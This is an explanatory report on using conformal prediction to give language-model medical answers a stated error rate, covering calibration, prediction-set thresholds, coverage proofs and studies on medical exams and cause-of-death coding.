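# Coverage guarantees for language model answers in medicine

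## Medical answers from language models and the idea of a stated error rate

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that lets users choose an error rate for a predictive model's outputs. If a hospital chooses an error rate of 10 percent, the method produces a list of possible answers for each patient instead of a single answer. Over many patients, about nine in ten lists contain the answer that the hospital's graders would mark as correct, provided that the new patients resemble the graded cases used to calibrate the method. Conformal prediction requires no knowledge of how the model works inside, so researchers have applied it to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

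A stated error rate would clearly be useful for medical answers. *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026), an editorial, cites OpenAI's report that more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness. They get answers in finished prose, usually with no indication of how often similar answers are wrong.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the model produces a marker that ends the answer.

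Suppose a patient describes an itchy rash and the answer so far reads "The most likely cause is". The model might give "eczema" a probability of 0.5 and "psoriasis" 0.3, with the remaining 0.2 spread over thousands of other tokens. Software that always took the most probable token would write "eczema" every time. Chatbots usually sample instead, drawing a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so about three runs in ten would name psoriasis. A setting called temperature raises or lowers the chance of drawing less probable tokens. Once "psoriasis" is in the text, the model computes later tokens to fit it, so the explanation of psoriasis reads as smoothly as an explanation of eczema would have.

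This is why the same question can get different answers. To account for this variation, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, tested 21 models on 29 clinical cases and ran each case three times. Average scores barely changed between runs, though individual answers can change without much effect on the average.

The 0.3 for "psoriasis" measures how well that word continues the passage, given the patterns in the training data, and only indirectly how likely the patient is to have the disease. Wording alone can distort the number, because "eczema" and "atopic dermatitis" can name the same condition and would split its probability between them. Many recent models also write out long reasoning before they answer, so the probability of the final word depends on the reasoning they happened to sample.

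### What a hospital or a patient can see

A patient using a chatbot sees only the text. A hospital that pays for access through a programming interface sends and receives text and can adjust a few settings. The company keeps the model's weights, the billions of learned numbers that determine its probabilities. A model that outsiders can query but not inspect is called a black-box model. By contrast, a hospital can download an open-weight model, run it on its own computers and read every probability.

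Some commercial interfaces return the logarithm of each token's probability along with the text. OpenAI has withdrawn this feature from its strongest reasoning models. The September 2026 entry for GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's *Changelog* rules out both log probabilities and custom temperature settings. More generally, OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6* tells developers to drop requests for log probabilities unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol lack that setting, so a hospital that wants token probabilities from this family must use GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6 Luna with reasoning switched off.

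Even when a model provides token probabilities, a hospital can't count on keeping access to them. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reported that requests that had worked a few days earlier were returning server errors. Other users found that the outcome varied with the model version and the number of alternative tokens they requested. These are users' reports, not company policy, but anyone building a safety check on token probabilities should expect similar disruptions.

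### Fluent answers without an error rate

*A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2025) cites the case of a man who developed bromism, or bromide poisoning, after consulting a language model about his diet. A single case can't show how often language models give harmful medical answers. Measuring that requires audits, which differ greatly in their questions and grading methods.

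One of the more negative audits of chatbots' medical answers appeared in *BMJ Open* in April 2026. According to BMJ Group's press release, *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, researchers put 50 prompts to each of five popular chatbots in February 2025. The prompts covered cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. The researchers judged 30 percent of the answers somewhat problematic and 20 percent highly problematic, meaning that a lay reader who followed them without professional guidance could plausibly come to harm or get an ineffective treatment. These rates probably overstate how often current chatbots give problematic answers in ordinary use, because the researchers wrote the prompts to push the chatbots towards misinformation and the models are now old. The finding about tone is more useful here. The chatbots declined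 only two of the 250 questions and answered the rest with consistent confidence and few caveats, so a reader could not tell from an answer's tone whether it was problematic.

Results are milder when newer models answer ordinary questions. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, published in November 2026, covers 44 answers about an injury to the cartilage and ligaments of the wrist. Eight contained an inaccurate or misleading statement, and none met the study's criterion for potentially harmful advice. Copilot and Gemini 3.5 Flash each had four such answers out of eleven, while ChatGPT 5.5 and Perplexity had none. A patient reading a Copilot answer would not see this error rate. Eleven answers without an error are also weak evidence of a low error rate, because a chatbot that erred in one answer in five would still answer eleven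 independent questions without a mistake about 9 percent of the time.

References at the end of an answer don't guarantee that it is reliable, because models can invent those too. In *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information*, the share of fabricated references ranged from 18.2 to 50.0 percent for ChatGPT-5.2. Readers are also poor at judging by instinct which answers to trust. Participants in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024) could not tell chatbot answers from doctors' answers, and they rated even the low-accuracy chatbot answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors'. The chatbot used in that experiment is long out of date, but the finding about readers probably still holds.

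### Accuracy, confidence and coverage

"The model is right 90 percent of the time" is a statement about accuracy, the share of single answers on a test that match the reference answer, which graders treat as correct. The figure is the same for every patient, whether the case is easy or hard, and it depends heavily on how the answers are marked. Rao and colleagues report overall accuracy between 81 and 90 percent for their 21 models. But on questions that asked for a list of possible diagnoses, the models' failure rates often exceeded 80 percent, because a question counted as failed unless the answer included every correct option and no incorrect one.

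"The model is 90 percent sure" describes confidence in a single answer, and the number changes from case to case. It may come from token probabilities or from asking the model to write down an estimate. It need not match how often such answers are correct. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that a neural network gets its probabilities by rescaling internal values to lie between 0 and 1, which does not make them match observed frequencies.

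When the two do agree, the model has good probability calibration. Take all the answers to which it attached 70 percent confidence: if 70 in every 100 are right, and the same holds at every other level, its probabilities mean what they appear to mean. The usual summary of any mismatch is the expected calibration error. One sorts the answers into bands by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averages the gaps, weighting each band by its share of the answers:

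ECE = Σ (answers in band ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in band − average confidence in band|

Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90 percent confidence, of which 75 are right, and another 100 at 60 percent, of which 55 are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 15 and 5 points, so the expected calibration error is their average, 10 points. A low value doesn't show that a model's answers are useful, because a program that guesses at random among four options and always reports 25 percent confidence has an expected calibration error of about zero.

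A prediction set is a list of all the candidate answers that fit a case well enough to pass a cut-off. For one patient with a rash, the set might contain only eczema, and for another it might contain eczema, psoriasis and ringworm. Coverage is the share of sets that contain the reference answer. If 900 of 1,000 sets contain it, coverage is 90 percent, whatever the model's accuracy or confidence.

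A model's coverage can be much higher than its accuracy on the same cases. *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports* used ten-item lists of diagnoses that older models had produced for 392 published cases. GPT-4, a model from 2023, ranked a correct diagnosis first in 54.6 percent of cases and included one somewhere on its list in 86.7 percent. The much weaker LLaMA2 ranked a correct diagnosis first in 23.0 percent, but its full lists reached 54.6 percent, the same as GPT-4's first choices. A better model can therefore reach the same coverage with a shorter list. Even a poor model can raise its coverage by listing more diagnoses, and a list of every known disease would have coverage of 100 percent.

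Those lists were not conformal prediction sets. Each had ten places regardless of how hard the case was, and the 86.7 percent was measured on 392 past cases and carries no guarantee for the next one.

### The assumption behind the promise

Conformal prediction relies on exchangeability to apply an error rate from old cases to a new one. The new case must be able to appear anywhere among the graded cases, so that their order carries no information. *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing* (Campos, Farinhas and colleagues, 2024) formally defines exchangeability as the joint probability of the cases staying the same under any reordering.

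A clinic might shuffle 100 patient records, grade the model's answers on 99 of them and hold back the last. Because the order is random, the last record is as likely as any other to be the one on which the model does worst. The method relies only on this symmetry, called exchangeability, to derive its cut-off. Exchangeability is a weaker condition than independence. Records drawn from a fixed pile without replacement are exchangeable but not independent, since each draw changes what remains. The assumption fails if the clinic grades answers for 99 adults and then applies the cut-off to a child, or grades answers in summer and applies the cut-off during a flu epidemic.

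### Prediction sets and the differential diagnosis

Doctors already work with a list of possibilities when they make a differential diagnosis, the set of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. They narrow it down by examination and tests. A prediction set also keeps several possibilities open, and in both cases a longer list tends to reflect more doubt.

Language models on their own seem to be weak at listing possible diagnoses early in a case. All 21 models in the study by Rao and colleagues reached the right final diagnosis more than 90 percent of the time once they had the full case, according to *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, a summary from Mass General Brigham, the hospital group that led the work. The models did much worse on the early lists, and Rao and colleagues conclude that models settle on single answers too soon. The strict marking exaggerates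 the contrast, since a list that included the patient's actual disease could still fail for omitting something else. The researchers also left optional reasoning settings off. Still, a method designed to produce a list, and to lengthen it when the model is unsure, addresses a real weakness.

Doctors' lists differ from prediction sets in that doctors rank the entries by danger as well as likelihood. Melanoma may stay on the list at a low probability because missing it would do so much harm. Hullman and colleagues point out that a prediction set offers no measure of how credible each member is. The standard cut-off also ignores the harm of missing a disease. Kladny and colleagues give an example from a model that classifies microscope images of colon tissue, where the set for one image contains two labels, normal lining and tissue associated with cancer. The correct label is normal lining,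 so the set counts as a success for coverage, but the doctor still has to determine whether the tissue is normal or associated with cancer.

Doctors also revise a differential as results come in, with a reason for each diagnosis they remove. A prediction set changes only when someone runs the model again with the new information, and the cut-off must then be set on graded cases that included the same kind of information. However, a prediction set comes with a stated rate at which it should contain the correct answer, which doctors do not ordinarily give for their differentials.

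### From Vovk to language models

Vladimir Vovk and colleagues set out conformal prediction in a 2005 book, well before modern language models. The original method retrains the model for every candidate answer to every new case, which is infeasible for a model that takes months and a data centre to train. The later "split" version trains the model once and sets the cut-off on a separate batch of graded cases, called the calibration set, so it can be used with a model that belongs to someone else.

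For years, few people outside statistics paid attention to conformal prediction. Campos and colleagues counted 16 computer science preprints that used the phrase in 2018 and 224 in 2023. Researchers also began applying the method to large language models in 2023. They started with multiple-choice exams, where the possible answers are a few letters and a prediction set is easy to define, and within months moved on to generated text, where the possible answers are unlimited.

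## How graded cases turn a score into a 90 percent guarantee

Split conformal prediction, which Papadopoulos and colleagues described in 2002, is easiest to understand with multiple-choice questions, because a language model gives each answer letter a probability.

### From a probability to a cut-off

Suppose a hospital has 99 multiple-choice questions about patients, each with four options and a reference answer that its doctors agreed on. These questions, which the model did not see in training, are the calibration set. The hospital wants lists of options that contain the reference answer 90 percent of the time. This percentage is the target level, written 1 − α, where α is the allowed error rate (here 0.1).

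The hospital runs the model on each question and reads off the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the next token. The model also gives some probability to other tokens, so software rescales the four numbers to add up to 1. The hospital then needs a score, a number that measures how badly an option fits according to the model. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, start with the simplest choice:

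score of an option = 1 − probability of that option

For each graded question, the hospital records the score of the correct option and ignores the others. A low number means that the model favoured the right answer, and a number near 1 means that it almost ruled the right answer out. The hospital sorts its 99 numbers from smallest to largest and takes the k-th smallest as the threshold, where

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

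Here n is the number of graded questions, and the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. With 99 questions and a target of 90 percent, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90. Say the 90th smallest score is 0.82.

Now a new question arrives, and nobody knows its answer. The prediction set keeps every option with a score of at most 0.82, which means every option with a probability of at least 0.18:

| Option | Probability | Score | In the set? |
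|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.45 | yes |
| B | 0.25 | 0.75 | yes |
| C | 0.15 | 0.85 | no |
| D | 0.05 | 0.95 | no |

The threshold stays the same for every new question, but the size of the set varies. If the model gave A a probability of 0.94, the set would contain only A, making it a singleton set. If the probabilities were 0.30, 0.27, 0.23 and 0.20, the set would contain all four options. A set can also be empty, which counts as a miss. With a threshold of 0.60, for example, an option would need a probability of at least 0.40, so none of those four would be included.

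The probabilities of A and B add up to only 0.80. Someone who trusted the model's probabilities would keep adding options until the total passed 0.90, ending up with A, B and C. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that this shortcut doesn't achieve the stated coverage in practice, because the model's probabilities are imperfect. Conformal prediction gets its 90 percent from the graded questions instead.

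### Why nine sets in ten contain the answer

Each of the new question's four options has a score, but we don't know which option is correct. The set contains the correct option exactly when that option's score is no higher than the threshold, which is the 90th smallest of the 99 graded scores. The remaining step is to work out how often this happens.

Put the hidden score in a line with the other 99, sorted from smallest to largest, and assume for now that no two are equal. If the new question is exchangeable with the graded ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. At place 90 or lower, at most 89 graded scores are below it, so it does not exceed the threshold and the correct option is in the set. At place 91 or higher, at least 90 graded scores are below it, and the set misses the correct option. Ninety of the 100 equally likely places give a hit, so the chance is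 90 percent. For any number of graded questions,

P(the set contains the reference answer) = k ÷ (n + 1) ≥ 1 − α

The formula includes the "+ 1" because the new question's score is ranked along with the graded ones. With ten graded questions, the new score can fall in any of eleven places. The formula gives k = ⌈9.9⌉ = 10, so the threshold is the tenth smallest score, and a new correct answer passes it 10/11 of the time, or about 91 percent. If the threshold were the ninth smallest score, nine of the ten graded correct answers would pass, but a new one would pass only 82 percent of the time.

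This probability is called marginal coverage because it averages over new cases and over possible calibration sets. A particular calibration set of 99 questions can produce a threshold that is somewhat too strict or too loose, and the chance for any one patient may differ from the average.

Campos and colleagues describe an equivalent procedure that gives each option a p-value. This is the number of graded scores at least as high as the option's score, plus one, all divided by n + 1. The set keeps the options whose p-value is above α. If seven of the 99 graded scores are 0.85 or higher, option C has a p-value of 8/100 = 0.08 and drops out. A correct answer would rarely fit as badly as C does, but this doesn't mean C has an 8 percent chance of being correct.

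### A poor model gives long lists

The proof uses only the order of the scores, not the model's accuracy. It would work just as well if the model were very inaccurate or if the scores were produced without a model.

Angelopoulos and Bates give the extreme case, in which the scores are random noise. If a computer draws every score at random between 0 and 1, the threshold comes out at about 0.9, so each option, including the correct one, passes nine times in ten. The sets have 90 percent coverage but are useless, because they contain 3.6 of the four options on average. A real model's scores are informative to the extent that its sets are smaller than this.

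Overconfidence doesn't break the guarantee either. If a model is confidently wrong on 30 of the 99 graded questions, giving the correct option a probability below 0.01 each time, those 30 scores are all above 0.99. The threshold, which is the 90th smallest score, is then also above 0.99, so almost any option will pass. With a better model, the correct answers get lower scores, so the threshold falls and more of the wrong options are excluded.

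The proof requires the hospital to choose its model, prompt and score before it looks at the calibration answers. An exercise in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, a textbook by Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), shows that the guarantee no longer holds if one compares two models on the calibration set, picks the one with the smaller error and then sets the threshold on the same cases. The chosen model may have done better partly by luck on those cases, and that luck won't carry over to new cases. The same problem arises when a hospital tries ten prompts and keeps the best. A hospital that wants to compare prompts should use other graded questions for the comparison.

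Exam questions that were in a model's training data cause a similar problem. Their correct answers will tend to get unusually low scores, so the threshold will be too strict for questions that weren't in that data.

### How far coverage can exceed the target

A promise of "at least 90 percent" would be worth little if the method could keep it by listing everything. An upper bound limits how far coverage can overshoot. When no two scores are equal, coverage is exactly k ÷ (n + 1), which is never more than

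1 − α + 1 ÷ (n + 1)

With 99 graded questions, coverage is exactly 90 percent. With 50, it is 46/51, or 90.2 percent. Rounding up matters more in small batches. With 18 graded questions, k is 18 and coverage is 18/19, or 94.7 percent.

Equal scores, or ties, can push coverage much higher. If a model gives all four options a probability of 0.25 on every question, every score is 0.75, so the threshold is 0.75, every option passes and coverage is 100 percent. The general bound in the textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore has an extra term, the probability that the new score equals one of the graded ones. Ties are likely when a score can take only a few values, such as a count of how often an answer turns up in 20 runs. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest adding a little random noise to the scores to break ties.

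Coverage overshoots the target in some experiments. A popular alternative score adds up the probabilities from the most likely option down to the one in question, so A, B, C and D in the example above would score 0.55, 0.80, 0.95 and 1.00. The resulting lists are called adaptive prediction sets. They are meant to correct the simple score's tendency to cover hard groups of cases too rarely and easy groups too often. But in *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), adaptive sets built from the small model Qwen3-8B had coverage between 93 and 100 percent on medical exam questions, against a target of 90. Ties may be part of the reason, since the least likely option always scores 1. A third score, which also used the model's answers to reworded versions of each question, kept coverage between 89.6 and 91.8 percent and gave the shortest sets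 in all 12 medical tests. The bound doesn't limit the length of the sets, and even these shortest sets averaged between 2.0 and 3.6 options.

The method also needs at least nine graded cases to exclude any option at a target of 90 percent, 19 at 95 percent, and 99 at 99 percent. With eight cases and a 90 percent target, k = ⌈9 × 0.9⌉ = 9, but there is no ninth smallest score. The largest of the eight is too low to be the threshold, because a new score has a 1/9 chance (about 11 percent) of exceeding it, and the target allows only 10 percent. The method therefore sets the threshold to infinity, and the set contains every option.

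### Early tests on exam questions

Kumar, Lu and colleagues ran this procedure on LLaMA-13B, an open-weight model now several generations old, in *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering* (2023). They used questions from 16 subjects in MMLU, a collection of four-option exam questions. These included anatomy, clinical knowledge, college medicine and professional medicine, as well as subjects such as marketing and formal logic.

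For each subject, the researchers wrote ten prompts that differed only in the sample question placed before the real one, and averaged the ten sets of probabilities. They then split each subject's questions at random into two halves, one to set the threshold and one to test it, and repeated this 100 times. Some subjects had only about 50 questions for setting the threshold in each split.

Coverage came out close to the 90 percent target when both halves belonged to the same subject, though not for every pairing of different subjects. The same-subject result is less impressive than it may sound. A random split makes the two halves exchangeable by construction, so the theorem already says what the average will be, and the experiment mostly confirms that the code works. The set lengths are more informative, because the theorem doesn't predict them. The last row of this table gives the length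 that random scores would need:

| Subject | Average options at 90 percent | Average options at 80 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Clinical knowledge | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Anatomy | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| College medicine | 3.4 | 2.8 |
| Professional medicine | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| Formal logic | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Random scores | 3.6 | 3.2 |

On medical questions, LLaMA-13B could rule out little more than half an option per question. On formal logic questions, its sets were no shorter than random ones. The medical sets had the promised coverage, but they would have given a doctor almost no help.

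Kumar and colleagues also found that, in every subject, the model's most probable option was right less often when the set was longer. In singleton sets, which contain only one option, that option was correct about 90 percent of the time in most subjects, well above the model's accuracy over all questions. They suggest using set length to send uncertain cases, such as those in disease screening, to a person. However, they observed this pattern in one model on one set of exams. The theorem guarantees average coverage over sets of all lengths, so coverage for singleton sets could fall well below 90 percent without contradicting it.

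More recent experiments have produced the same main results. In *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026), average coverage over 100 random splits was within 0.6 percentage points of the target in all 24 combinations of model, language, type of probability and error rate. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) tested newer open models and some of OpenAI's GPT models on two medical exam datasets, and larger prediction sets were still associated with lower accuracy. They had to leave out OpenAI's reasoning models because those models don't provide token probabilities.

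The lists have become much shorter as models improved. *Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2025) tested three models with 70 billion parameters on four-option questions from six medical specialties, and the lists averaged between 1.08 and 1.40 options. It used different questions from Kumar and colleagues and a different score, based on 20 sampled answers per question, but the drop from more than three options is too large for these differences alone to explain.

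The shortest sets, from Llama-3.1-70B, had coverage of only 85.5 percent against a target of 90 percent. Testoni and Calixto attribute this to overconfidence and poor generalization from the calibration questions to the test questions. Overconfidence alone can't be the cause, because it would raise the threshold and lengthen the sets. Chance could account for part of the shortfall. Another possible cause is that only answers that appeared among the 20 samples could enter a set. If a model gives the same wrong answer 20 times, no threshold can add the right one, and the proof doesn't apply because it requires the correct option to always be among the candidates.

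### Coding causes of death

Official coding of causes of death is a more natural use for prediction sets than exam questions, because there are thousands of possible codes instead of four options and people already check the results. When someone dies in Portugal, a doctor describes the causes in free text, and specialist coders at the Directorate-General of Health assign the underlying cause a code from the International Classification of Diseases. In *ICD coding of death certificates with generative language models*, Coutinho, Correia and colleagues (2026) trained small LLaMA-3.2 models to assign this code. They had 843,103 certificates from 2014 to 2021, with 3,644 different codes. The models ran on local servers because the records are confidential.

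The probabilities for the codes came from two versions of the model. One had an extra layer that gave every code a probability directly. The other wrote the code's description as text, while software blocked any token that would not lead to a valid description. This second version generated ten candidates per certificate, ranked them by their average log probability per token, and converted these scores into probabilities. Any code outside the ten got a probability of zero. Each version chose the same code as the human coders in about 81 percent of cases.

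With α at 0.1, the prediction set contained a single code for the large majority of certificates in both versions. With random scores, the sets would have needed about 3,280 codes to reach the same coverage. The sets could be this short because the model's first choice was right four times in five, so longer lists on a minority of certificates were enough to bring coverage to 90 percent.

Coutinho and colleagues also considered lower error rates but rejected them because the sets became much larger. One reason, in the text-writing version, is that the ten candidates sometimes omit the correct code, which then has a score of 1. If that happens in more than 1 percent of the calibration cases, a 99 percent target forces the threshold up to 1, and all 3,644 codes pass.

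Accuracy also varied widely, from 91 percent for cancers to 53 percent for people under 25 and 44 percent for external causes such as accidents. In the last two groups the sets must either be longer or miss more often, and we can't tell which from an overall figure of 90 percent. Accuracy fell to 75 percent on certificates from the last six months of 2021, which the researchers had kept out of training.

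The Directorate-General is considering a system in which coders approve or change the model's suggestions. Coders who tried prototypes said the suggestions fitted easily into their work, but this feedback came from interviews and meetings, so it can't show whether a list of codes leads to better decisions than a single suggestion. When the model lists several codes, the coder at least knows that the certificate needs a closer look. A single code is harder to act on, because it is sometimes wrong and the 90 percent guarantee is an average over lists of all lengths.

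## When the model's probabilities are wrong or hidden

A hospital often can't see a commercial model's token probabilities, and an open-weight model's probabilities may be badly wrong. The coverage guarantee holds in both cases because its proof doesn't depend on accurate scores. But unreliable probabilities make the lists longer, sometimes too long to be useful.

### An overconfident model on the 99 questions

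The hospital in the earlier example kept every option with a probability of at least 0.18. Suppose it switches to a model that puts nearly all its probability on one option, even when that option is wrong. On 89 of the 99 graded questions, the correct option gets a probability above 0.005. On one question it gets exactly 0.005, and on the other nine it gets less. The 90th smallest score is therefore 0.995, so the prediction set for a new question keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.005.

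A new question then has probabilities of 0.97, 0.02, 0.007 and 0.003. Taken at face value, these make the first option almost certain. The set would have contained only that option with the old threshold, but it contains three with the new one. The ten graded questions on which the model gave the correct answer almost no probability have raised the threshold enough to compensate for the model's overconfidence.

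Inflated confidence alone doesn't lengthen the lists. If software squared every score, the new threshold would be the square of the old one, and every option would fall on the same side of it as before. Any other change that keeps all the scores in the same order would also leave the lists unchanged. The lists grow when the model gives correct options on some questions the same tiny probabilities that it gives wrong options on others, because any threshold low enough to include those correct options also includes the wrong ones.

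### Two overconfident models in English and Arabic

*Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (November 2026) measured this effect in two small open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B and Jais-adapted-7B (a version of Llama 2 extended for Arabic). The English test had 2,816 four-option questions from Indian medical entrance exams. The Arabic test had 4,927 questions, most with four options and some with five or six.

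Both models were overconfident in both languages, with expected calibration errors between 0.242 and 0.486. Qwen gave its answer a probability above 0.99 on 69 percent of the English questions, and only 65.6 percent of those answers were right. It did the same on 55 percent of the Arabic questions, and 52.0 percent of those answers were right. Jais never gave an answer a probability above 0.99, but its average confidence was about 61 percent in English and 62 percent in Arabic, far above its accuracy.

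Coverage stayed on target throughout, but the lists were long. At a 90 percent target, they contained between 63 and 89 percent of the options on average, while a random selection would need 90 percent. In this table, the "scaled" columns show the results after a correction called temperature scaling:

| Model and language | Accuracy | Calibration error, raw | Calibration error, scaled | Options per list, raw | Options per list, scaled |
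|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, English | 56.1% | 0.386 | 0.068 | 2.51 | 2.51 |
| Qwen, Arabic | 43.0% | 0.486 | 0.035 | 3.25 | 3.26 |
| Jais, English | 36.9% | 0.242 | 0.042 | 3.36 | 3.44 |
| Jais, Arabic | 30.8% | 0.309 | 0.042 | 3.63 | 3.68 |

Calibration error is a poor guide to list length. Jais had the lowest raw error on the English questions, yet its lists there were almost one option longer than Qwen's. Accuracy is a much better guide, since the lists get longer as accuracy falls. The English and Arabic questions differ in subject, level and number of options, so the table can't show whether the models are worse at Arabic itself.

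Reading the right probabilities takes some care even with open weights. On Arabic questions, Jais often answered with the Arabic spelling of an option letter, so the Latin letters A, B, C and so on held only 48 percent of its next-token probability. Including the Arabic letters raised the total to 93 percent and changed the model's top option on 35 percent of the questions, but barely affected its accuracy.

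### Why temperature scaling didn't shorten the lists

Temperature scaling corrects overconfident probabilities with a single number, T. Software raises each option's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1:

new probability of option i = pᵢ^(1/T) ÷ Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

A T above 1 evens out the probabilities, just as a higher temperature setting does in a chatbot. With T = 2, the formula takes square roots and rescales them to sum to 1, so 0.97, 0.02, 0.007 and 0.003 become 0.78, 0.11, 0.07 and 0.04. With T = 8.7, the average value fitted to Qwen's English answers, the 0.97 falls to 0.37. The most probable option stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change.

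The usual choice of T is the value that makes the correct answers to a batch of graded questions as probable as possible. For the prediction sets, the researcher chose T on a quarter of the questions, set the threshold on a different quarter and tested on the remaining half. This kept the calibration set separate from the choice of score, as the proof requires.

Temperature scaling removed between 82 and 93 percent of the calibration error, but the average list stayed the same length or got slightly longer. This is because the temperature, T, changes the size of the probabilities much more than their order across questions. If every question had only two options, T wouldn't change that order, and every list would stay the same. With four options, T changes the order somewhat, because an option's new probability also depends on how the model divided the remaining probability among the other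 three. With T = 2, an option at 0.02 rises to 0.11 if one rival had 0.97, but only to 0.09 if two rivals had 0.49 and 0.48.

Scaling tends to lengthen the lists when the model was nearly certain and shorten them when it spread its probability across several options. Among Qwen's English lists, the share with one option fell from 30 to 23 percent, and the share with all four fell from 33 to 25 percent. The average length stayed at 2.51 options.

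A model can also have a low calibration error after scaling when its answers are little better than chance. In one test split, 98 percent of Jais's scaled confidences on Arabic questions were close to 27 or 33 percent, not far above chance. The calibration error was only 0.042 because these confidences roughly matched the model's accuracy, but they barely separated right answers from wrong ones. This separation is commonly measured by the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for random confidence and 1 for perfect separation. When confidence was measured by the gap between the top two options, Jais had an AUROC of 0.579 in Arabic, and Qwen had 0.734 in English.

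A hospital that wants shorter lists therefore needs a score that better separates right options from wrong ones, and this score doesn't have to be a probability.

### Counting repeated answers

A hospital that can't see any probabilities can ask the model the same question many times and count the answers. If option B comes up in 6 of 20 runs, its frequency is 0.30 and its score is 0.70.

It would take a great many runs to recover the model's actual probabilities this way. Su, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *API Is Enough*, calculated how many samples are needed to estimate a probability to within one percentage point with 95 percent confidence:

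(1.96 ÷ (2 × 0.01))² = 9,604

However, conformal prediction uses only the order of the scores, so they proposed to make do with a few dozen samples.

The drawback is that many scores are then equal. Twenty samples allow only 21 frequencies, so the threshold can take only 21 values. Suppose the correct option came up at least three times on 86 of the hospital's 99 graded questions, exactly twice on 8 and less often on 5. The 90th smallest score belongs to an option that came up twice, so the threshold is 0.90 and the set keeps every option that came up at least twice. About 95 percent of correct answers will pass. The next stricter threshold would let through only about 87 percent, and no threshold falls between the two. The guarantee still holds, but the lists are longer than it requires.

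The hospital also pays for every query. Its 99 calibration questions require 1,980 queries, and each new patient requires another 20. If the model writes out long reasoning before it answers, this is slow as well as expensive.

Su and colleagues broke the ties by also measuring how widely the answers to a question are spread and how close each answer is in meaning to the most common one. On trivia questions with an allowed error of 20 percent, frequency alone gave lists of nearly 6.5 answers on average, and adding the two measures cut this to 4.27. On multiple-choice exams, their combined score gave the shortest lists, or tied for the shortest, in 12 of 16 subjects, even though the two competing scores used token probabilities. The tests used Llama-2 models, which are long out of date. Newer models don't remove the problem of ties, because a model that gives the same answer in all 20 runs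 on most questions gives all of those answers the same frequency.

Ke, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness Coverage Evaluation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, used plain frequencies over 20 samples. They tested four models with between 1 and 3 billion parameters on 2,000 questions from each of three exam collections. With an allowed error of 10 percent, the average list had all four options in 9 of the 12 combinations of model and collection. As with the codes for causes of death, the threshold rises to 1 if the correct answer is missing too often, here on more than about a tenth of the calibration questions. (In free text, a correct answer that never comes up is harder to deal with, because software can't simply add it to the list.)

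The results for Qwen2.5-3B show how coarse the threshold can get. On MMLU questions, the model's lists averaged 4.00 options at an allowed error of 20 percent, 1.06 at 30 percent, and 0.83 at every setting from 40 to 90 percent. A hospital that asked for 60 percent coverage would apparently get the same lists as one that asked for 10 percent.

Ke and colleagues claim strict control of the error rate, but some of their numbers contradict this. With an allowed error of 10 percent, the lists from their two Llama models left out the correct answer on 13 to 20 percent of questions from one collection. The 20 percent figure occurred even with about 1,000 calibration questions, far too many for chance to explain the excess. Yet in another table, the same model's lists average 4.00 options at that allowed error, and a list of all four options always includes the correct answer. The code or the tables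 probably contain a mistake, since the theorem rules out such results.

Studies disagree on whether frequencies are better or worse than token probabilities. In the experiments by Ke and colleagues, token probabilities separated right from wrong answers better in 11 of 12 comparisons, by up to 0.16 in AUROC. But when Testoni and Calixto tested ten open models, the spread of answers over ten samples did better than both token probabilities and stated confidence. The format of the answers may explain the difference. Ke and colleagues had the models answer with a single letter, whose probability bears directly on the choice. Testoni and Calixto had them write long answers and averaged the probabilities of all the tokens, most of which have little to do with which option the model picked. Chatbots usually write long answers too, so frequencies are probably the better choice for them.

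### Asking the model how sure it is

Stated confidence requires far fewer queries, only one per question, or two if the model answers first and rates its answer afterwards. The hospital asks the model to write a percentage next to each option, and the score is 1 minus that percentage. The model has to rate every option, because a single percentage for its chosen answer leaves the others without a score.

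Stated percentages also produce ties if the model keeps using the same few numbers. If a model always writes 94 percent for its preferred option and 2 percent for each of the other three, its non-empty lists can only have one option or all four. If its preferred option is right 85 percent of the time and the target is 90 percent, every list will have all four.

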